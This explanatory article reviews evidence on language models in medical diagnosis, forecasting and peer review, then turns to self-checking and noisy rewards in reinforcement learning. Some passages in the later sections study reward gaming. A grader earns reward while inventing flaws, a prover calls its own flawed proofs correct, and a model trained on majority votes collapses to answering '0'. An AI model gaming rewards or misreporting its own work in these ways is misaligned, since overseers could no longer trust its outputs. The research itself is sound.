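The widest reported gap between a language model and doctors comes from the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft's researchers described in *Science* on October 22, 2026. They tested it on 304 difficult cases that *The New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, an error rate of 17%. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without, so their error rates were 64% and 78%.

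*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains the test in detail. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils have not improved with antibiotics. The model or physician can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a single final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

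At first, the gatekeeper returned "not available" for any test the published case did not mention. This revealed which tests mattered, so the researchers had it generate made-up results that fitted the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but none had leaked the diagnosis.

A third model, OpenAI's o3, compared the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. MAI-DxO also got its best results using o3, so the judge might have been biased towards answers like its own. To test this, Microsoft's physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people. They disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those they thought its grade was too strict.

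The physicians who set the 2025 baseline were 17 primary-care doctors and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same chat interface as the models, with no limit on time or tests, and spent about 12 minutes on each case. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, partly because the cases are online. The physicians' average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best of them reached 41%.

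The 36% in *Science* shows how much such a restriction matters, since references closed 14 points of a 61-point gap, or nearly a quarter. A larger problem is that in a hospital, specialists or teams handle cases this hard, a point that *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) attributes to the news site TechCrunch. A fair expert baseline needs people working in their own speciality, so the result shows that MAI-DxO makes fewer errors than a generalist working alone, but not that it makes fewer than the experts who would normally see these patients.

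### Where the accuracy came from

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions for an existing model, and Microsoft did not train the model's parameters. The instructions make the model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for consistency.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. The working diagnosis from o3 alone was a reaction to antibiotics. It ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and its final diagnosis was wrong. MAI-DxO included poisons available in the hospital among the possible causes and generated a question about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. It reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

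The 2025 figures separate the contribution of the instructions from that of the model. Costs are estimates for tests and visits.

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
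| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

(The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases and the models all 304, but the models tended to do better on the newest ones.)

Without a budget limit, MAI-DxO added 3.3 points to o3's accuracy, which could be chance. o3 alone scored 58.7 points higher than the physicians. Most of the advantage over physicians therefore came from the underlying model, and the clearest effect of MAI-DxO's instructions was to lower costs. The instructions helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) also reports that the results depend heavily on the model used.

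Training on verifiable rewards may explain o3's lead over GPT-4o, since o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not. If so, the benefit transferred to medicine from training on mathematics and code. But the two models differ in other ways, and o3's tests and visits cost nearly three times as much. Even GPT-4o did better than the best physician, so broad medical knowledge from pretraining probably explains much of both models' performance.

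None of the 304 patients was healthy, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives, which matter in ordinary practice. Suppose 10 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and a system detects it in 83% of them but also wrongly diagnoses it in 1% of the others. It would find about eight real cases and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one in 13 of its diagnoses of that disease would be right.

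*Science* also reported on a second set of more typical emergency-department cases, where MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, a narrower but still large gap. These were also simulations, and they did not measure treatment or patient outcomes.

### Tests closer to real care

A study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, published in *Science* in April 2026, tested OpenAI's o1 on records of real emergency patients. The researchers graded diagnoses at three moments, from triage (the first assessment on arrival) to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model and was already old when the study appeared.

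According to Reason, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one at triage in 67.1% of cases, while two experienced physicians did so in 55.3% and 50%. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. There were 76 patients, so the percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 38 cases. The nine-case lead over the better physician suggests that o1 was more accurate, but chance could account for part of it.

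o1's lead over physicians was much larger on written cases. It included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for physicians. On five cases about what to do next, o1 averaged 89% and physicians 34%. These results also reflect general training, since nobody had trained the model for the study.

A model can reach the correct final diagnosis without reasoning well. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. This need not contradict the o1 result, because a list can include the right disease and still omit a dangerous one that the doctor ought to rule out. A reward for the final diagnosis alone would not penalise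 that omission.

Treatment is harder still to grade, because nobody sees how the patient would have done on a different treatment. Researchers often grade it against clinical guidelines. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026) summarises a comparison of AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, with 21 primary-care doctors in scenarios. AMIE reasoned about disease management as well as the doctors did, and its plans were more precise and followed guidelines more closely. Guidelines summarise what experts recommend, so grading against them cannot show that another treatment is better than the recommended one.

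The best evidence from real care concerns doctors who use a model as an assistant. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 visits. Some clinicians had a GPT-4o-based assistant that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes, and others worked without it. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and judged diagnostic errors to be 16% less common with the assistant, and treatment errors 13% less common. About the same share of patients in each group later said they felt no better.

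A 16% reduction is far smaller than one might expect from the simulations. Most clinic patients have common complaints, which leave less room for improvement, and clinicians can ignore warnings. This gain came from better use of an existing model, without training on patients' outcomes.

Microsoft also intends to test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess and compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. EconoTimes described the study as planned, with no start date, while 박 reported that it had begun.

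### The dispute with the American Medical Association

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, drew a much stronger conclusion in the association's own journal, *JAMA*, in 2026. *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the two surveyed hundreds of studies and concluded that AI already surpasses doctors at five basic tasks, including questioning patients, diagnosis and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to do better at the intellectual side of medicine than doctors working alone or with AI, and they expect the gap to widen as models improve.

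John Whyte, the association's chief executive, objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that others contradicted the conclusion. He cited a February 2026 *Nature* article in which most patients had trouble getting the expertise they needed from a chatbot. Whyte sees potential in the tools, but only within a care plan that a physician governs.

The first objection applies to MAI-DxO but less to the o1 study, which used real records and blinded graders, although o1 gave its opinion only on paper. The point about patients is harder to answer. MAI-DxO questioned a gatekeeper that knew the whole case and replied in clinical language. A frightened patient may forget a symptom or not think it worth mentioning, and a model that diagnoses well from complete answers can fail when it gets incomplete ones.

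Emanuel and Khosla's claim about doctors working with AI depends on when the doctor overrules the model. Suppose that a model is right in 83 of 100 cases and that a doctor overrules it in 20. If the model was right in a of those 20 cases and the doctor in b, the pair is right in

83 − a + b

cases. A doctor who overruled at random would discard about 17 right answers and gain at most three. A doctor who overruled mainly when the model was wrong might discard eight and gain nine, which would make the pair slightly better than the model. Doctors thus need not be more accurate than the model overall to improve on it, as long as they can recognise its mistakes. The MAI-DxO and o1 comparisons did not test this, because in both of them people and models worked separately. The Nairobi study compared doctors with and without an assistant, but never let the model act alone.

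### Finding errors in clinical papers

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing answers by planting known errors. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers for a medical journal read papers into which the researchers had inserted 14 methodological errors.

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models the same kind of task. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that the models found between 53% and 99% of the errors on average, while people had found about 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, finding 99% of the serious errors, while GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

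Because the models might have seen the old papers during pretraining, the team added randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed key without being told which model had written each one. The graders and the top-scoring model all come from Anthropic, so a similar style could have raised that model's score a little, but hardly enough to explain a lead of more than 70 points over people.

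The 27% figure for human reviewers is not fully comparable, because they were doing an ordinary review almost two decades earlier, and a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. Current reviewers would probably find more if they were asked to find every error and paid for each one.

Гоменюк gives no false-alarm rate, and without one we can't tell much from a detection rate about how useful a review is. If one reviewer finds 13 of 14 errors among 20 objections and another finds the same 13 among 200, both detect 93% of the errors. An editor could act on the first review, but would have to investigate 187 mistaken or trivial objections in the second. False alarms are hard to count with the fixed key, because an objection that isn't on it may identify a real error that nobody planted.

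The models in this study were general-purpose, so their success is another case of transfer. Finding planted errors could also become a training task, since such errors are easy to produce and check. The reward would need to penalise false objections, or a model could get the maximum reward by objecting to everything.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast has a clear answer once the event has happened or failed to happen. The difficulty is that a single outcome says little about whether the stated probability was sensible. Forecasters therefore use the Brier score, the average over many questions of

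(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that someone gives an 80% chance to one event, which happens, and a 30% chance to another, which also happens. The first scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.265. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. This is the same squared penalty that RLCR uses to reward honest confidence.

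If the event's true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero when p equals q. The second term does not depend on the forecast. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so no forecaster, human or machine, can expect to score better than 0.21 on such events. Someone who always says 100% can expect a score of 0.30.

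Luck can hide this difference. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 100% will score better than one who says 70% in 70% of cases. Over ten such independent events, the overconfident forecaster still scores better about 15% of the time, and over 100 events, less than 0.1% of the time.

The lowest expected Brier score a forecaster can achieve depends on the information they have. Suppose polls give a candidate a 60% chance, and a private survey would move this to 90% or 30%, each equally likely. Without the survey, the best expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With it, the best is the average of 0.09 and 0.21, or 0.15. A model can therefore beat experts by finding information they lack or by making better use of the same information.

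### Models and superforecasters

ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Its human baseline includes superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. As a rough guide, a well-calibrated forecaster would score about 0.08 if 91% sure of every answer and about 0.10 if 89% sure.

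The institute extended the trend and estimated that models would catch up in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Several generations of models have appeared since GPT-4.5, so the 2025 scores do not show who leads now. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so its lead over the other models at the time suggests that broad knowledge mattered more for forecasting than training on mathematics and code.

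Turtel and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model directly on forecasting. They gave it resolved questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events, along with earlier news headlines, and used the negative Brier score as the reward. The trained model was about as accurate as o1, a much stronger general model, and better calibrated. Here the gain did come from training on the outcome, but the model was still far less accurate than superforecasters.

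Forecasting also required a change to the algorithm. Suppose a model gives four forecasts for an event whose true chance is 70%. The table shows each forecast's advantage under ordinary GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. It also shows the average advantages at that 70% rate, with and without the division.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average with division | Average without division |
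|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.50 | +1.28 | −0.66 | +0.005 |
| 70% | −0.26 | +0.51 | −0.03 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.62 | −0.39 | +0.32 | +0.005 |
| 90% | +1.14 | −1.40 | +0.38 | −0.025 |

Whether or not the event happens, one of the extreme forecasts gets the largest advantage, rather than the correct forecast of 70%. Averaged over many similar events, the 70% forecast gets the largest advantage if the algorithm only subtracts the mean reward, but the 90% forecast does if the algorithm also divides by the rewards' spread. The four rewards are closer together when the event happens, so dividing by their spread exaggerates the small benefit of overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues removed the division in their version of GRPO.

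Even with the right formula, the signal is weak because, without division, the averages are tiny compared with the swings from individual outcomes. Training therefore needs many resolved questions, and Turtel and colleagues added synthetic questions to the real ones. New questions can take months or years to resolve. Old questions give an immediate reward, but they are useful only if the model's training text ends before the outcome was known, so fewer of them work for newer models.

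## Can a model check its own answers well enough to learn from them?

Medicine and forecasting are short of answers to train on, and a model that could judge its own work would need fewer of them. Researchers have tried three approaches. The first asks a finished model to reconsider its answer. The second trains a model to check answers, using an answer key or expert grades to score its checking. The third uses no outside answers and rewards the model according to its own verdicts. Models learn to check much better with outside answers. Training on their own verdicts alone often improves them at first and then makes them worse.

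### Asking a model to reconsider

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two, so its wrong answers rose from 9 to 22. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer may push it towards one of them.

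Earlier studies had reported gains from this procedure, but they had used the answer key to stop the model from revising right answers. With that help, GPT-4 reached 97.5%. Without it, the model has to repair more answers than it spoils. If it is right on a share a of questions, repairs a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share g of its right ones, accuracy rises only if

(1 − a) × f > a × g

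If the model starts at 95.5% accuracy, revising its answers raises accuracy only if it is more than 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong.

Newer models do better, especially when they can test an answer against explicit conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Finding such values can be hard, but checking them only requires going through the list. The table compares SAT with BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). All figures are shares of all questions.

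| Model | Task | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | SAT | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | HLE | 13.5% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

On SAT, revision removed about 66% of errors on average across five models. On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed almost as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. DeepSeek's larger gain on HLE may be partly due to chance. HLE kept only questions that leading models had failed, so a model's first choice can be right less often than a random guess, which would be right 20% of the time with five options. In that case, switching to any other option would tend to help.

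A second attempt also takes extra computation, which might be better used for majority voting. With nine responses per problem, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 88.2% with majority voting and 83.0% when copies of the model debated. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting.

Reasoning models already revise some of their work before they answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that they regularly re-examine a step even when no error has appeared, which ordinary models rarely do. However, *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of these checks only confirm the first answer.

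A model's written reasoning may not show whether it corrected an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning. Qwen3-4B openly recovered from 42.7% of them on GSM8K and 81.9% on a set of MATH problems. R1 models openly corrected fewer than 6% on GSM8K, but in 55% to 78% of cases they left the error uncorrected in the text and still gave the right final answer.

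### Learning to check with an answer key

RISE, a method from Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, trains a model to solve problems and check its solutions at the same time. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. A program compares the final answers with the key and gives 1 for a match, −0.5 for a wrong answer and −1 for an answer without the required box.
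2. The model receives some of its own solutions back, with instructions to criticise each one and predict its score.
3. The program rewards a prediction if it equals the score from the first part.
4. A single PPO update uses the rewards for both solving and checking.

The same answer key is used to grade both the solutions and the model's checks of them, so nobody has to label the checks by hand. Liu and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models on 8,523 problems, with and without the checking task. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. Its last column shows the highest score a checker could get by calling every solution wrong.

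| Parameters | Solving, ordinary RLVR | Solving, RISE | Checking, ordinary RLVR | Checking, RISE | Checking, if it rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

After ordinary RLVR, the models' checking scores were close to their solving scores. A model that approved everything it wrote would show the same pattern. RISE removed much of this overconfidence, but the smallest model's checking score of 74.5% is no better than it would get by rejecting every solution. That model did learn to tell right from wrong on MATH, the easiest of the five tests, where it correctly judged 75.9% of its solutions and solved 54.6% of the problems.

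Getting better at checking answers barely improved a model's ability to solve problems, but it helped a little in choosing among several attempts. When the largest model weighted four answers by its own scores, its accuracy was 1.9 points higher than with a plain majority vote. When a model practiced checking solutions collected earlier from another model instead of its own current ones, it solved problems about as well but was much worse at checking.

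In one problem, the task is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 written with only the digits 0 and 2. The model without practice in checking its answers gave 222 and checked only that it was divisible by 2 and 3, but a multiple of 30 must also be divisible by 5. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked both the last digit and the sum of the digits.

### A proof grader and a prover

Proofs have no final answer to compare, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first had to train a grader. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and predict its score, with a reward of

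1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

A grader can earn this reward by predicting the right score for a bad proof, even if it invents the flaw it reports. The researchers therefore had experts judge the grader's reports and trained a second grader on those judgements. Multiplying the first grader's reward by the second's assessment raised the average quality of the first grader's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second grader. The accuracy of the first grader's scores stayed the same.

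The grader's scores then served as the reward for a prover. When the prover graded its own work, it tended to call proofs correct even where the separate grader easily found flaws. Its reward therefore had two parts:

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the prover's own assessment)

A prover that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it accurately describes what is wrong. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the prover maximizes its reward by finding and fixing the flaws before it finishes.

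As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples. The researchers ran many independent gradings of each new proof and used further gradings to confirm any reported flaws. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or 1 if no report of a flaw held up. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labels, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with those of experts.

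For each of the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 gradings. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. The Putnam problems had been public for about a year, so some solutions may have been in the training text.

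On problems it failed to solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. This is the strongest evidence here that a model can learn to judge its own work, but it learned with help from experts. Both graders were first trained on expert judgements, and the automatic labels depended on that training.

### Learning from the model's own verdicts

Two common rewards need no answers from outside the model. One, the majority-vote reward, treats the model's most common answer to a question as correct. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, sampled 16 answers to each question and gave a reward of 1 to those that matched the most common answer and 0 to the rest.

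The other reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from an even spread. With V possible tokens, of which token v has probability p_v, the reward at each position is

sum over all v of (1/V) × ln(1/(V × p_v))

and the answer's reward is the average over its positions. If there were only two tokens, a 50–50 split would earn 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61. It makes no difference whether the favoured token is right.

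A majority vote can also reinforce a mistake. In the earlier example, a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers 10% of the time. In a group of ten answers with those proportions, majority voting gives the six common wrong answers a reward of 1 and the other four 0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.49, so GRPO gives each common wrong answer an advantage of +0.82 and each of the others, including the three right ones, −1.22. With an answer key, each right answer would have had +1.53. Once the common wrong answer's share reaches 80%, any right answer gets −2.0. When all ten answers are the same wrong one, they all earn the full reward, and training has no signal left to correct the error.

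If the 60% majority had been right, the model would have become more accurate with the same numbers. Accuracy can therefore rise at first, towards the share of questions on which the majority was already right. It also helps if the wrong answers differ from one another. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong majority and so correctly earned no reward. In my example of a 60% wrong majority, by contrast, nine of the ten rewards are wrong.

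Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with both rewards. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. With majority voting, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama 3.2 3B got worse at mathematics even as its training reward rose. Only models with extra pretraining in mathematics improved and stayed stable.

A wrong majority explains why the gains stop, but the collapse also involved a shortcut. By step 846, Qwen2.5-3B was giving the final answer "0" to unrelated questions. In a problem about a sugar solution, its reasoning contained the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was "0". Because all its attempts agreed, each earned the full reward.

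*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes the same early success and later collapse, and attributes both to training that sharpens the model's initial preferences. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards in one of the paper's majority-vote runs fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. The damage is not inevitable, since small training sets prevented collapse and even wrong majorities sometimes improved reasoning.

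A modest amount of outside checking can prevent much of it. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepts a majority answer only if it passes a Lean proof check. In one comparison, the method averaged 35.40 over nine tests, against 35.56 for training with the answer key. In another study, supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

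### Judges that share mistakes

Using several different models as judges would help more if they made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the formula for effective votes gives

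9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

A panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Methods that gave better judges more weight closed at most 11% of this gap. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Even an unlimited number of such judges would count as only about 2.6 independent ones.

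People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes when choosing the better of two responses, a task closer to grading answers.

A judge can also become less useful as the answers improve. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes easier to spot. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound.

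Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions, and the weak model is right half the time and the strong one 90% of the time. Keeping only the accepted solutions would raise the share that are correct from 50% to 74% for the weak model, but only from 90% to 91% for the strong one.

Zhou and colleagues compared different answering models rather than following one model through training. If the same thing happens during training, a fixed judge will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. DeepSeekMath-V2 reduced this risk by retraining its grader on the prover's newest proofs.

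## What happens to training when the checker makes mistakes?

Checkers that don't depend on the model's own verdicts also make mistakes. For example, weak tests can pass incorrect code, and a proof checker can accept a proof of a misstated theorem. Random mistakes usually slow training without changing its direction. Mistakes that follow a pattern can do more damage, because the model may learn the pattern instead of the task.

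### How much of the signal survives

A checker's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. The number J combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

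Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so J is 0.7. A model writes 100 answers, and 50 are right. The checker accepts 45 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so the mean reward is 0.55. Right answers earn 0.9 on average, 0.35 above the mean, and wrong answers earn 0.2, 0.35 below it. With a perfect checker, both distances would be 0.5. The mistakes have shrunk the signal to 0.7 of its full size, which is J.

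The same holds for any share c of right answers. Writing FP and FN for the two error rates, the mean reward is FP + J × c. Subtracting it leaves, on average,

right answers: (1 − FN) − (FP + J × c) = J × (1 − c)

wrong answers: FP − (FP + J × c) = −J × c

With a perfect checker these would be 1 − c and −c, so the mistakes multiply both by J.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a large group, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. The checker's mistakes also change σ, so J describes the loss of signal in ordinary GRPO only approximately. All these formulas assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right.

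### What happens as J passes zero

Because σ is positive, the sign of J determines the direction of training. Rad and colleagues predict that when J is above zero, the model's errors eventually disappear, as they would with a perfect checker. The checker's mistakes only slow training, which takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. If J is zero, the model stops learning, and if J is negative, training makes wrong answers more likely.

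To test how checker errors affect training, one study trained a three-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly altered the test results to produce chosen error rates. It ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 new problems on its first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
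| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

A checker only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The results fit the predicted direction well, but they don't establish that the checker's mistakes affect only the speed of learning. Every run stopped after two passes through the problems, when the models trained with less reliable checkers were still behind. The researchers also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. With that penalty, their theory predicts that a lower J leaves a permanently higher error rate, because the weaker signal can't move the model as far from the original.

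### The dispute over noisy data

Some studies have found that training tolerates very unreliable rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, reversing every reward on a random 40% of questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. J was 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the theory also predicts improvement. Training failed when they reversed the rewards on 50% of questions, which makes J zero.

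Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why this kind of mistake does limited harm. Reversing all the rewards in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A − p × A = (1 − 2p) × A

which still points the right way if p is below one half. In their own experiments on short Python problems, reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. With only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

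Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion. They re-examined an earlier result, described in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, in which another Qwen model gained 24.6 points on MATH-500 from training on correct labels and 21.2 from training on wrong ones. They found that at least 16.4% of the "wrong" labels were right. In some cases the original answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the comparison program failed to recognize an equivalent form of the answer.

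With those labels removed, the model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower than the one trained on correct labels, and no better than one rewarded merely for putting an answer in a box. The average score over five tests fell further as the share of wrong labels rose, from a 1.5-point drop at 10% to a 9.8-point drop at 100%.

They also studied ordinary human mistakes, using questions that a model has to translate into SQL, a language for searching databases. In a sample of 600 training questions, they found and corrected errors in 372 (62%). Five models trained on the corrected questions were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the originals.

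Much of the conflict comes from differences in the kind of mistake. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, and in the 150 steps they plot, training covered at most a third of their 57,000 problems, so the model probably never trained on the same mistake twice and the mistakes could cancel out. Zhu and Kang's model trained on the same wrong labels three times, and each was an answer the model tended to give. On such a question, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts a common wrong one, so J is negative there even if it is 0.9 over the whole training set.

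The effect of checker errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that a Llama model collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Qwen models seem unusually easy to improve on MATH-500. Even random rewards, for which J is zero, raised one Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One suspected reason is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama did so in 3.8%.

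Lv and colleagues' data suggest that most of their gain did not depend on accurate checking. When they ignored the answers and rewarded phrases typical of careful reasoning, the model peaked at 70.2%. The peak was 5.6 points higher with correct rewards and 1.8 points higher with 40% of the rewards reversed. The reversals therefore removed about two thirds of the benefit of checking answers, though this estimate is rough because it compares peak scores, which may partly reflect luck.

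The training setup explains some of the remaining differences. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random reversals lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a drift penalty and no clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about six points in a short test. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing 10% of individual answers hurt training more than reversing 10% of whole groups, whereas Lv and colleagues had expected individual reversals to matter little. A claim that training tolerates 40% noise therefore holds only for a particular kind of noise, model and setup.

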